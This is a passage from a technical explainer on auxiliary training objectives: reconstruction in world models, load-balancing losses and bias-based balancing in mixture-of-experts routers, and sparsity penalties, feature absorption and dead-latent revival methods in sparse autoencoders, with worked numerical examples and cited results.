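The middle column matters most because its agents differ from VIBES mainly in the objective. Reconstruction lowered scores the most on Ball in cup and Reacher, where success depends on a small ball or target. It made little difference on Cheetah and raised scores on Walker. This pattern would fit the variance example if the robot's own body is large enough to be worth reconstructing, but Freed and colleagues call it an open question when reconstruction remains competitive. Tomar and colleagues used Ball in cup to study sparse reward, so avoiding reconstruction did not prevent learning on a sparse-reward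 task.

In a second experiment, a robot arm lifted a cube or turned a tap in front of photographs of real rooms, and the photograph stayed fixed during each episode. DreamerV3 with 10.5 million parameters scored 607 on the cube task and 851 on the tap task. VIBES, with 3.3 million parameters, scored 562 and 757, but neither difference was statistically significant. DreamerV3 with 0.7 million parameters scored 435 and 105. These results fit the idea that reconstruction is harmful mainly when a model has limited capacity, although larger models also have other advantages.

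The larger DreamerV3 still encoded the rooms. For each image in the cube task, Freed and colleagues found the five images from other episodes with the most similar codes. In DreamerV3, 40.9 per cent of these showed the same room, compared with 8.0 per cent in VIBES and about 1.1 per cent for an encoder that ignored the room. A distorted representation therefore need not produce worse behaviour. The distortion may matter more if the agent later has to work in unfamiliar rooms, which this measure does not test.

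Small objects are a problem even without a distracting background. In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) shrank the important objects in five control tasks, for example reducing Reacher's target to a third of its original size. Their model has no decoder and instead learns to predict each feature of the image encoder's output from the agent's latent state, while keeping the predicted features uncorrelated. The loss first rescales every feature to the same variance, so features that vary more don't count for more.

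R2-Dreamer did substantially better than DreamerV3 on the shrunken objects. It was only competitive with DreamerV3 on 20 standard control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks, but removing the decoder made training 1.59 times faster than in Morihira and colleagues' own version of Dreamer. They did not test R2-Dreamer on moving backgrounds.

Until recently, reconstruction kept an advantage in some settings. Hauri and Zenke (2026) report in *Dreamer-CDP* that earlier models without reconstruction did worse than Dreamer on Crafter, a survival game. Their model, which predicts continuous, deterministic codes instead of pixels, matches Dreamer on that game. The 2026 results suggest that developers can now replace reconstruction without losing much on standard tasks, and gain a lot when the relevant objects are small or the background is distracting.

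### What happens without an auxiliary task

When Morihira and colleagues removed Dreamer's reconstruction decoder without adding another visual objective, scores on the 20 standard tasks fell well below those of R2-Dreamer. Scores for DreamerPro, which has no decoder and relies on randomly shifted images, fell almost as far when they removed the shifts.

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, explain mathematically how a representation can collapse and how auxiliary tasks steer it. They study temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimated value of each state towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If reward is always zero, the correct estimate is zero everywhere. The initial estimates are a mixture of patterns across the states, and each pattern shrinks over time t by a factor of

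exp(−(1 − γμ)t)

where μ is an eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities. Roughly, it measures how well a pattern persists from one step to the next.

Suppose a maze has two rooms joined by a narrow door, and γ = 0.99. A pattern that distinguishes the rooms might have μ = 0.98, because the agent seldom changes rooms, and one that distinguishes positions within a room might have μ = 0.5. At t = 10, the first retains 74 per cent of its original size and the second only 0.6 per cent. The estimates therefore reflect the layout of the maze, even without any reward. By t = 200, the room pattern has also shrunk to about 0.3 per cent.

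A learner that waits for each episode's total reward would reach the same final values, but all its patterns would shrink at the same rate, so it would not learn the layout in the process. Lyle and Rowland conclude that an agent's representation depends on how it learns as well as what it learns.

They then prove that a network's features follow the same equation if the network makes a very large number of value predictions from random, fixed output weights. With zero reward, the features first line up with the most persistent patterns and then shrink to zero. Giving each prediction its own random reward function prevents the shrinking, because the rewards keep pushing the features away from zero.

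In Atari games, an agent with random reward functions generally did well when reward was sparse, including on the difficult Montezuma's Revenge. It also improved on some games with frequent rewards, but was unstable on Seaquest. So objectives other than reconstruction can also protect against collapse. Like reconstruction, though, random rewards do not necessarily select useful features, since a background that stays fixed throughout an episode is also a persistent pattern.

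The theory has important limits. In a small grid world where the output weights could also change, a feature first resembled a smooth, persistent pattern but later converged to a jagged one, which the theorem does not predict. Lyle and Rowland also analyse only tasks that predict values. They leave other tasks, which would include reconstruction, to future work.

### Features for the next task

The other defence of reconstruction is that information useless for one task may be essential for the next. A robot that learns to walk can ignore the cups on a table until someone asks it to pick one up. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues prove that an ideal bisimulation code can serve a new task if the new reward depends only on factors that also affected the old reward. In their experiments, an encoder trained on walking also worked for standing and running. They say it would not work for picking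 up objects, because it would have learned to ignore them. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that VIBES has the same limitation, so developers must retrain its representation when the reward changes.

This argument shows that a narrow representation can fail on a new task, but not that reconstruction produces a better one. In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) tested transfer in a small maze. They trained agents to reach one goal, with one of eight auxiliary tasks or none, then froze the representation and trained a new value network for each of 173 goals. Learning to reach several imaginary goals helped most with ordinary ReLU units, and predicting the agent's future features was among the most helpful tasks with a sparser kind of unit. Reconstruction and reward prediction were generally not useful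 with either kind of unit.

The maze is not an ideal test of the defence, because every goal required the same information, the agent's position, so the first task ignored nothing that a later one needed. The case for reconstruction is strongest when developers do not yet know the later tasks and can train a large model. Freed and colleagues cite DreamerV4 as an example of this approach, which learns general representations from unlabelled video but needs a much larger model and far more data. For a small agent with a single known task, the evidence favours predicting rewards and latent states, with some safeguard against collapse.

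## Load-balancing losses and expert specialisation

A load-balancing loss affects which parts of a network process each input. Developers use it in mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few of their experts on each token. OLMoE, an open language model, selects 8 of the 64 experts in each layer, so it uses 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters for each token.

### How the layer chooses experts

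The layer receives a token's representation x. Its router has a vector rᵢ for each expert i and calculates a score zᵢ = rᵢ · x. A softmax usually turns the scores into probabilities sᵢ, proportional to exp(zᵢ). Some routers instead apply a sigmoid to each score. The layer runs the k experts with the highest values and adds up their outputs Eᵢ(x), each weighted by its sᵢ. If four experts have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and k is 2, the output is 0.5E₁(x) + 0.3E₂(x). The other two experts don't run, so this token doesn't train them.

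In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert that gets slightly more tokens early in training can improve faster, so the router learns to send it still more. In the extreme case, called routing collapse, a few experts process nearly all the tokens and the other experts' parameters are wasted.

Uneven load also slows computation. Developers often put experts on different chips, and the layer can't finish until the busiest chip does. If four experts on four chips receive 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent of the tokens, they take about 2.8 times as long as with equal loads. Researchers often report the imbalance as MaxVio, the busiest expert's load divided by its fair share, minus 1, which is 1.8 here.

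Developers usually use one loss term both to train every expert and to keep the chips busy, but these goals have different requirements. An expert needs enough tokens over the whole of training to learn, and 10 per cent of the total may be plenty. The chips stay busy only if the experts' loads are nearly equal among the tokens being processed at the same moment. Li (2026) points out in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* that developers can also balance the hardware load by copying busy experts or moving them between chips, without changing which expert processes which token.

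### The loss for four experts

The usual load-balancing loss is

α N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of selections that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. If the average probabilities match the loads, four experts give these values:

| Loads (per cent) | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 4 × 4 × 0.25² | 1 × α |
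| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 4 × (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²) | 2.08 × α |
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 4 × 1² | 4 × α |

The counts fᵢ aren't differentiable, so training treats them as constants. In the second row, the loss rises by 2.8α per unit of probability on the busy expert and by 0.4α per unit on each of the others, which pushes the router towards the others.

The loss measures balance only approximately, because an expert's share of the tokens can differ from its average router probability. With two experts and one selected per token, a router might give expert A a probability of 0.51 for 60 per cent of tokens and 0.1 for the rest. A then receives 60 per cent of the tokens, but its average probability is only 0.35. The loss is 0.94α, lower than the α of a balanced router, so developers need to count the tokens each expert receives as well as monitor the loss.

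The term also penalises an uneven split that the data would justify. Suppose 70 per cent of the training text is ordinary prose and the rest is equal parts code, mathematics and Chinese, with one expert for each of the four. A router that reliably sent each kind of text to its own expert would incur the 2.08α penalty in the table. With α = 0.01, a common setting, equal loads would give a lower total loss as long as balancing raised the main loss by less than 0.0108. That is an increase of about 1 per cent in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better). Using more, smaller experts reduces the conflict. With 64 experts, a model could use about 45 for prose and six or so for each of the other subjects, and be both specialised and balanced.

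### Does balanced load mean specialised experts?

A load-balancing loss contains no information about which expert suits which token. A router that chose experts at random would balance the load perfectly, but no expert would specialise. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) makes this point about balancing terms in general. They depend on the router's scores and on totals over many tokens, so they can make the router use idle experts, but they don't measure which choice would have predicted a difficult token better.

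A balanced load does not guarantee that every expert is competent. In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Teng, Li and Wen (2026) kept the balancing loss and gave more weight to tokens and experts with high losses. When they forced tokens to go to middle-ranked experts, the rise in loss was 4.3 per cent smaller than in a model with ordinary training.

Experts can still specialise under a load-balancing loss. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, trained their model with this loss and found experts that specialised in certain domains and vocabulary. Specialisation therefore needs to be measured separately from load, for example by comparing how often each expert processes code and prose.

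### Interference gradients

The main loss affects the router only through the weights of the selected experts. With sigmoid scores, or a softmax over the selected experts alone, a token changes only the router vectors of the experts that processed it. With a softmax over all experts, the main loss also changes the other experts' router vectors, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The balancing loss includes the average probability of every expert, so each token changes every router vector.

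For a batch of T tokens, the gradient with respect to one token's score for expert i is

(α/T) sᵢ (N fᵢ − Σ sⱼ N fⱼ)

If the loads are again 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, and the router gives a code token probabilities of 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, the balancing loss's gradients with respect to the router scores are 0.216, −0.168, −0.024 and −0.024, in units of α/T. Even if only the second expert processed the token, the balancing loss still pushes up the scores of the third and fourth, regardless of how well they would handle code. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, call these interference gradients because they can conflict with the gradient of the language-modelling loss.

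Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, studied how load-balancing losses affect the router. Under the main loss, a router vector and the input weights of its expert receive updates in the direction of the same tokens, so the two should grow similar. The balancing loss adds updates to the router vector from tokens that the expert never processed. The researchers trained two one-billion-parameter models from the same starting weights, one with the balancing loss and one with a bias-based method that sends no balancing gradient to the router. They measured the average cosine similarity between router vectors in each model.

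| Layer | With the loss | With biases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

The vectors were nearly three times more similar with the load-balancing loss. Ahrac and colleagues suggest that each vector absorbs part of the average token, which pulls them all in one direction.

However, the model with the balancing loss also had a router z-loss, which keeps scores from growing too large, and this could explain much of the difference. The four gradients in the example add up to zero, as they always do for the balancing loss, so under plain gradient descent that loss can't move all the router vectors the same way. (The experiment used AdamW, which rescales gradients, so the cancellation would not be exact.) The z-loss can do so through its penalty on the square of ln Σ exp(zⱼ). For 64 equal scores, that penalty is zero when each score is −4.16, and the simplest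 way to reach that score is for all the vectors to share a component that points away from the average token.

A shared component may also do little harm, because it adds the same amount to every expert's score, which changes neither the ranking nor the softmax output. Perplexity was 15.09 for the model with the loss and 15.01 for the model without it. When Ahrac and colleagues examined OLMoE, which was trained with both terms, higher router scores were still associated with stronger responses inside the chosen experts. The study is good evidence that the usual training recipe changes the router's geometry, but weaker evidence that the balancing loss is responsible or that the change matters much.

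### The case for the loss

Muennighoff and colleagues trained models with and without the load-balancing loss, using α = 0.01. Without it, the first mixture-of-experts layer initially sent every token to a single expert. It later began to use a second, while the others stayed almost idle. The model with the load-balancing loss soon had lower training and validation losses, excluding the balancing term itself. The researchers kept the term but called removing it an important direction for research, because forcing the model to use all experts about equally could prevent specialisation.

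The comparison shows that using the loss is better than letting routing collapse, but not that the loss is the best way to prevent collapse. Milder imbalance may do little harm. In *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, Hou and Yurtsever (2026) trained small models with 64 experts per layer, switching the data to code halfway through. Without balancing, 16 to 24 per cent of the experts ended up with less than a hundredth of their fair share. Yet perplexity on code, at about 3.2 to 3.3, was at most 0.02 higher than with the loss. They ran only one seed without balancing, and code alone may not need many experts.

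### Balancing with biases

Wang and colleagues proposed a method that balances the load without a gradient. Each expert has a bias bᵢ, which starts at zero. The layer selects the experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ but still weights their outputs by sᵢ alone. After each batch, the algorithm counts the tokens that each expert received and updates the bias:

bᵢ ← bᵢ + u × sign(average count − count for expert i)

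With u = 0.001, each batch lowers an overloaded expert's bias by 0.001 and raises an underloaded expert's bias by 0.001. Suppose a token's scores are 0.600 for an overloaded expert and 0.591 for an underloaded one. The gap between the biases grows by 0.002 per batch, so if the scores stay the same, the token switches experts after five batches. The algorithm uses counts from earlier batches because the load on the current text would reveal information about tokens the model has yet to predict.

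Wang and colleagues compared the method with a balancing loss of α = 0.001:

| Total parameters | Method | Perplexity | MaxVio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Loss | 9.56 | 0.72 |
| 1 billion | Biases | 9.50 | 0.04 |
| 3 billion | Loss | 7.97 | 0.52 |
| 3 billion | Biases | 7.92 | 0.04 |

Balance improves greatly, and perplexity improves by about 0.6 per cent. Hou and Yurtsever explain why biases balance the load so much better than a loss does. With a loss, training settles where the balancing gradient cancels the part of the main gradient that favours imbalance. Some imbalance must remain, because the balancing gradient depends on it. A bias keeps its value after the load evens out, so it can keep counteracting the tendency towards imbalance.

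Han and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, treat the method as a way of solving an assignment problem, which is to maximise the total of the router's scores while giving every expert the same number of tokens. The biases act as Lagrange multipliers for the equal-load constraint, and each update moves them one step towards their optimal values. If the scores never change and the steps are small enough, every load ends up within N − 1 tokens of its target, where N is the number of experts. In their experiments, with 64 experts and about 24,600 selections per expert in each batch, that would be a deviation of at most 0.3 per cent. Real scores change throughout training, and for that case they prove a weaker result that applies to steps that shrink over time.

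Biases have not always done better than the loss. Teng and colleagues found that a 10.3-billion-parameter model with biases averaged 64.3 per cent on seven benchmarks, compared with 66.3 per cent for one with the loss. They updated the biases at a rate of u = 0.01, which Wang and colleagues had found too high. But in a smaller model, biases did about three points worse than the loss at both 0.01 and 0.001.

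### Forced balance without a gradient

Removing the gradient stops it from interfering with the router's weights, but the model must still balance its load. In Han and Zhong's formulation, equal load is an explicit constraint in the problem that the biases are used to solve. If the router's first choices would split the tokens 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent among four experts, equal loads require sending 45 per cent of all tokens to experts that the router ranks lower. Biases enforce this constraint much more strictly than the usual loss does.

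Hou and Yurtsever found that with the load-balancing loss, the router's choices depended less on the subject of the text. With biases, the router's own scores kept most of their variation between subjects, but the biases overrode these differences when the router selected experts.

The drawback appeared when they trained the released OLMoE model further on code. They tried the original bias rule and their own version, in which each step is proportional to the imbalance. The table includes perplexity on the earlier training data and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

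| Method | MaxVio | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on earlier data | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | – | 2.40 | 5.46 | 55% |
| No balancing | 5.83 | 2.19 | 7.23 | 50% |
| Loss | 4.43 | 2.19 | 7.21 | 49% |
| Biases, fixed steps | 1.01 | 2.19 | 7.36 | 46% |
| Biases, proportional steps | 0.90 | 2.19 | 7.39 | 46% |

All four methods learned the new data equally well, but the models with biases forgot more of the old data. The researchers attribute this to the biases pushing code tokens onto experts that had specialised in other subjects, overwriting what those experts had learned. They did not test this explanation directly, but the same pattern appeared when they first let each method settle on the earlier data.

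### Balance within a sequence or across a batch

The number of tokens over which expert loads are balanced may matter more than whether the pressure to balance them comes from a gradient. Large training runs split each batch into micro-batches of a few sequences, often from a single domain, and common software calculates the loss separately for each micro-batch. Suppose half the training text is code and half is prose, and a model has two experts that specialise in code and two that specialise in prose. Over the whole batch, the loads are equal and the loss is at its minimum, α. In a micro-batch of code, the two code experts each take half the load and the others take none, so the same routing doubles the loss to 4 × (0.5² + 0.5²) × α = 2α.

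Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, compared the two by sharing expert counts across machines. The table shows results for a model with 3.4 billion parameters.

| Method | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 4 | 8.167 | 41.6% |
| Loss | 512 | 8.038 | 43.5% |
| Biases | 4 | 8.521 | 41.3% |
| Biases | 512 | 8.080 | 42.7% |

Balancing over more sequences helped both methods. The loss slightly outperformed the biases at each scope, although the two models also used different functions to turn scores into weights. This casts doubt on the usual explanation of Wang and colleagues' results. They defined their loss over a single sequence but updated the biases using counts from a whole batch, so some of the advantage they attributed to removing the gradient may have come from the wider scope.

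A further test showed that the variety of the tokens mattered, not their number. When Qiu and colleagues calculated the loss from a random sample of the whole batch, no larger than a micro-batch, perplexity was 8.041, almost as good as with all 512 sequences. Experts also specialised more under the wider scope. On mathematics, many experts were chosen for over 20 per cent of tokens, but none for more than 15 per cent under the narrow scope.

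Lowering the loss coefficient α was no substitute for balancing over more sequences. With balance computed over four sequences, cutting α from 0.008 to 0.001 improved perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.159. Relaxing the loss later in training only partly undid its effect. In longer runs of 100,000 steps, perplexity was 7.383 with balance over two sequences and 7.199 with balance over 512. Switching from two to 512 after 10,000 steps gave 7.283, which recovered about half the difference, probably because routers settle into their choices early.

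The wider scope slowed training of a 43-billion-parameter model by 5.8 per cent, mostly because loads were less even at any given moment. To keep the chips busy, Qiu and colleagues added a second balancing loss within each micro-batch, with 1 per cent of the weight of the main loss, which still kept the experts in training. This cut the slowdown to 2.6 per cent and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

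### What large models use

Both approaches appear in recent large models. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 calculates its loss over the whole batch, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-VL use biases. Han and Zhong report that DeepSeek-V4 also uses biases.

Models that use the "auxiliary-loss-free" method often have an auxiliary loss as well. DeepSeek-V3 adds a weak one within each sequence, and *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) states that DeepSeek's developers found the method's biases insufficient alone. The training recipe in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) also combines the two, with a coefficient of 0.001 for the sequence loss. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a coefficient of 0.0005, which the model's developers consider relatively high and use to keep experts balanced on data unlike the pretraining mixture. They also shrink the bias updates during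 training.

The extra loss seems to have little effect on perplexity, at least in small models. In Ahrac and colleagues' one-billion-parameter model, adding it to biases raised perplexity only from 15.01 to 15.03. It did not improve overall balance, as MaxVio rose from 0.08 to 0.10. However, the loss is meant to spread the load within each sequence, and MaxVio measures balance only over whole batches.

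## Revival losses and sparsity penalties in sparse autoencoders

Idle units are a bigger problem in sparse autoencoders than in mixture-of-experts models. A sparse autoencoder can have millions of units, most of which may never activate without countermeasures. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to find out what another network represents. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and a sparse autoencoder tries to recover the individual directions.

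It takes a vector of activations x from the language model and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is the latent's decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstruction x̂. The main objective is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Because z usually has many more entries than x, the autoencoder could reconstruct x in many uninformative ways. Developers therefore add an L1 penalty, λ Σ zᵢ, which favours having few active (nonzero) latents. A researcher can then read the passages on which a latent is active and give it a label such as "anger".

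The penalty helps define the task, since a code in which every latent fires on every word would be no easier to read than the original activations. It also costs accuracy. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, gives these figures for a one-layer language model and 131,072 latents:

| λ | Active latents per input | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
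| 2 | 99.6 | 3.1% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 38.7 | 6.6% | 96.4% |
| 10 | 20.1 | 13.1% | 91.4% |

Loss recovered measures how well the language model predicts text when x̂ replaces x, usually on a scale where replacing x with zeros scores 0 per cent. Because this baseline is very low, the scores look better than they are. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder on GPT-4 with 16 million latents, and it scored 98.2 per cent. With its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of the computing power.

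### Shrinkage

An L1 penalty makes active latents too weak. Suppose x contains a single feature of strength a, and one latent with activation z has a decoder vector of length 1 in that direction. The total loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets an activation of 0.9, one of strength 0.2 gets 0.1, and one of strength 0.1 or less gets none.

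Training could also lower the penalty without increasing sparsity, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder vector, which leaves x̂ unchanged. Developers prevent this by fixing the vectors' lengths at 1 or by multiplying each activation by its vector's length in the penalty.

In February 2024, Anthropic reported trying to fix shrinkage with a penalty based on the tanh function, which rises steeply near zero and then levels off. tanh(4z) is 0.38 at z = 0.1 and 0.999 at z = 1, so shrinking a strongly active latent barely reduces the penalty. The new penalty improved both of the team's usual measures, recovering more of the language model's loss for a given number of active latents, often by a wide margin. But the latents were much harder to interpret, and some fired on more than 10 per cent of inputs. The team could not fix this and set the idea aside.

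Gao and colleagues removed the penalty. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the others to zero, so developers choose the number of active latents directly and no penalty pushes their values towards zero.

### Absorption: "starts with S" and "short"

Pressure for sparsity can also change what a latent represents. Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" and "short" as perpendicular directions of length 1. The word "short" starts with S, so its activation vector is the sum of the two. If an autoencoder has one latent for each concept, both latents activate at strength 1, and the L1 penalty is 2.

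The autoencoder can reduce the sparsity penalty by turning the "short" latent's decoder vector towards the sum of the two directions. The sum has length √2, so a decoder vector of length 1 needs an activation of about 1.41 to reconstruct it. The reconstruction is equally good, and the penalty falls by 29 per cent. The "starts with S" latent must then stay inactive on "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would contain the "starts with S" direction twice. The latent still fires on other words that start with S, so a researcher who reads the examples that activate it most strongly will probably label it "starts with S" and miss the exception.

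In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption. They first produced it using artificial data with four features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only together with another, the more general latent stopped firing when both features were present, and the more specific latent represented both features' directions.

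They then found the "short" case in a real autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. One latent in layer 3 detected words starting with S fairly well but did not fire on "short", while a latent for the word "short" did. The second latent's decoder vector pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's did, but the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" component from its vector. The language model was therefore relying on information that the apparent "starts with S" latent had missed.

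To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to recognise each first letter from the model's activations. They counted a case of absorption when the probe recognised the letter, the main latents for that letter did not fire, and a single other latent pointing partly in the probe's direction had by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. The measure probably undercounts absorption, since it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent fires only weakly. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because after that the model has moved the information to another token.

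Adjusting the coefficient does not solve the problem. Absorption was more common in sparser and wider autoencoders, but less sparse ones had the opposite fault, with latents firing on words that did not start with their letter. TopK does not solve it either, because the merged latent uses one of the k places instead of two. Chanin and colleagues point out that absorption matters most when a latent must detect every case of a behaviour such as deception.

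SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, measures how accurately the best single latent predicts a labelled concept, which should reveal such gaps. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found that SAEBench scores vary too much between runs to show small differences between designs. They instead built artificial data with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, including hierarchies like the one between "starts with S" and "short". The best autoencoder's latents detected the true features with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for ordinary probes trained on the same data.

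Part of the gap comes from the reconstruction loss, which can favour latents that mix features when an autoencoder has too few latents. Suppose it has only one latent for two perpendicular features of strength 1, A and B. B is present in half the inputs that contain A and never appears alone. A latent that points along A leaves an average squared error of 0.5 on the inputs that contain A. Turning it 32 degrees towards B reduces the error to 0.19, but the latent no longer represents either feature. In an earlier paper, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argued that setting the wrong number of active latents also leads to wrong features.

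### A penalty across inputs

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose another auxiliary objective to reduce absorption in *C2R*. They prove that both L1 and TopK favour absorption when reconstruction is equally good, and attribute this to both scoring each input separately. Their penalty is instead computed over a whole batch. For each latent, it takes the square root of the sum of the latent's squared activations, then adds these values for pairs of similar latents.

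Suppose that out of 100 words, 25 start with S and 5 of those are "short". With separate latents, the "starts with S" latent fires 25 times and the "short" latent fires 5 times. With absorption, the "starts with S" latent fires 20 times at strength 1, and the "short" latent fires 5 times at strength 1.41.

| Solution | L1 penalty | Penalty across the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 25 + 5 = 30 | √25 + √5 = 7.24 |
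| Absorption | 20 + 5 × 1.41 = 27.1 | √20 + √10 = 7.63 |

The batch penalty reverses the preference, but in this simple setting it does so only if the general feature appears more often without the specific one than with it. If 15 of the 25 words were "short", absorption would again have the lower penalty. Jin and colleagues found that a similar condition held for 88.1 per cent of the pairs that showed absorption in trained autoencoders with 65,536 latents.

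The full method applies the penalty only between each latent and the one with the most similar decoder vector, and weights it by the square of their similarity. Without this restriction, the penalty would push unrelated features to merge. Jin and colleagues report less absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. The penalty could plausibly also merge distinct concepts whose directions happen to be close.

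### Why latents die

In practice, researchers count a latent as dead if it has not fired for a set number of tokens, often 10 million. ReLU is flat for negative values, so a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every input receives no gradient from the reconstruction loss or the sparsity penalty.

Early in training, a latent's decoder vector points in a random direction, so firing rarely helps the reconstruction but always incurs the L1 penalty. Each time the latent fires, training makes it less likely to fire again, and it may stop firing before its vector points in a useful direction. Anthropic gave this explanation in its February 2024 update for a large cluster of latents that almost never fired. TopK has no such penalty but causes a similar problem, because latents outside the top k receive no gradient.

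Larger autoencoders tend to have a higher proportion of dead latents. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic autoencoder with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. In their own tests without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of latents died, which made reconstruction substantially worse and wasted most of the computation.

### AuxK

Gao and colleagues' revival loss, AuxK, trains dead latents to explain whatever the live ones have missed. For each input, it works as follows:

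1. The autoencoder computes its reconstruction x̂ as usual, which leaves a residual e = x − x̂.
2. Among the latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens, the algorithm selects those with the highest values on this input, typically 512 of them.
3. The decoder uses only these latents to produce an estimate ê of the residual.
4. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖², with α typically 1/32.

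The revival loss gives a dead latent a gradient that turns it towards something the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Once the latent's value is high enough to enter the top k, it fires normally and no longer counts as dead, so the revival loss stops acting on it. The reconstruction loss then determines whether it keeps firing. If it doesn't fire for another 10 million tokens, the revival loss acts on it again.

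The term adds about 10 per cent to training compute, and results are not very sensitive to α or to the number of latents selected. At large scale it very occasionally produced invalid numbers, which Gao and colleagues replaced with zero to keep the run from collapsing.

Only 7 per cent of the latents were dead in the 16-million-latent autoencoder, but the fall from 90 per cent cannot be attributed to AuxK alone. The 90 per cent figure comes from a 2-million-latent autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small, and the 7 per cent figure from the larger one, trained on GPT-4. The larger autoencoder also started with each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder vector, so that the latent responded to the same direction that it wrote. In tests on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues attributed most of the reduction in dead latents to the combination of AuxK and this initialisation.

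### Ghost grads and resampling

AuxK resembles ghost grads, an earlier revival loss that Anthropic proposed in January 2024. Ghost grads also trains dead latents on the residual, but its procedure is more complicated. Latents that have not activated for 2 million tokens go through a second pass, which replaces ReLU with an exponential function so that each latent has a positive output and a gradient. The algorithm scales their combined output to half the length of the residual and measures the squared error between the two. It then rescales this error to equal the ordinary reconstruction loss and adds it to the total.

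Before ghost grads, Anthropic used resampling, which adds nothing to the loss. At intervals during training, resampling gives dead latents new weights aimed at inputs that the live latents reconstruct badly. Even with resampling, more than half the latents in a very large autoencoder could be dead. Anthropic reported that ghost grads left very few dead latents, often none, and performed at least as well as resampling for the same number of live latents. Ghost grads roughly doubled the computation.

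In February, Anthropic reported that a bug had marked every latent as dead for the first part of training, so the ghost-grads revival loss had acted on all of them. Fixing the bug made the results worse, even though the comparison excluded the ghost-grads term from the loss. Anthropic also said that ghost grads had been a big improvement on one-layer language models but had made little difference in early tests on larger ones, and that it did not understand well why the method worked.

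By March, several of Anthropic's earlier additions no longer gave a meaningful benefit once it had fixed other bugs and improved the rest of its training. A note on the January proposal now refers readers to the March update for a changed view of ghost grads.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported independent tests of ghost grads in a 2024 progress update, using language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Ghost grads kept latents alive and did better than training with no countermeasure, but they usually recovered less loss than resampling at the same number of active latents.

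They also found a likely explanation for the helpful bug. Ghost grads fixes the total size of the dead latents' output, so each dead latent gets a larger gradient when there are fewer of them. Among 100,000 latents, a single dead one would receive about 10,000 times the update that each would receive if 10,000 were dead. The researchers multiplied the loss by the fraction of latents that were dead (0.00001 in the first case and 0.1 in the second), so each dead latent gets the same update in both.

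This change made ghost grads competitive with resampling, though the Google DeepMind team saw no compelling reason to switch. The change also removed the benefit of the bug. Under the original loss, results kept improving as the researchers treated all latents as dead for longer, up to 100,000 steps, but the length of this period made little difference under the corrected loss. The bug had probably helped by spreading an oversized gradient over more latents.

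### Is an active latent a real feature?

A revived latent may not represent another feature of the language model. A revival loss acts directly on whether latents fire, so by Goodhart's law the number of dead latents becomes a less reliable sign of the autoencoder's quality.

The count also depends on how long researchers wait before calling a latent dead. A latent that fires at random about once every 5 million tokens has a 67 per cent chance of staying silent for 2 million tokens, the threshold in ghost grads, but only a 14 per cent chance for 10 million. A longer threshold therefore gives a lower count for the same autoencoder. A long threshold can still be right for a very large autoencoder. If 32 of 16 million latents fire on each token, the average latent fires only 20 times in 10 million tokens.

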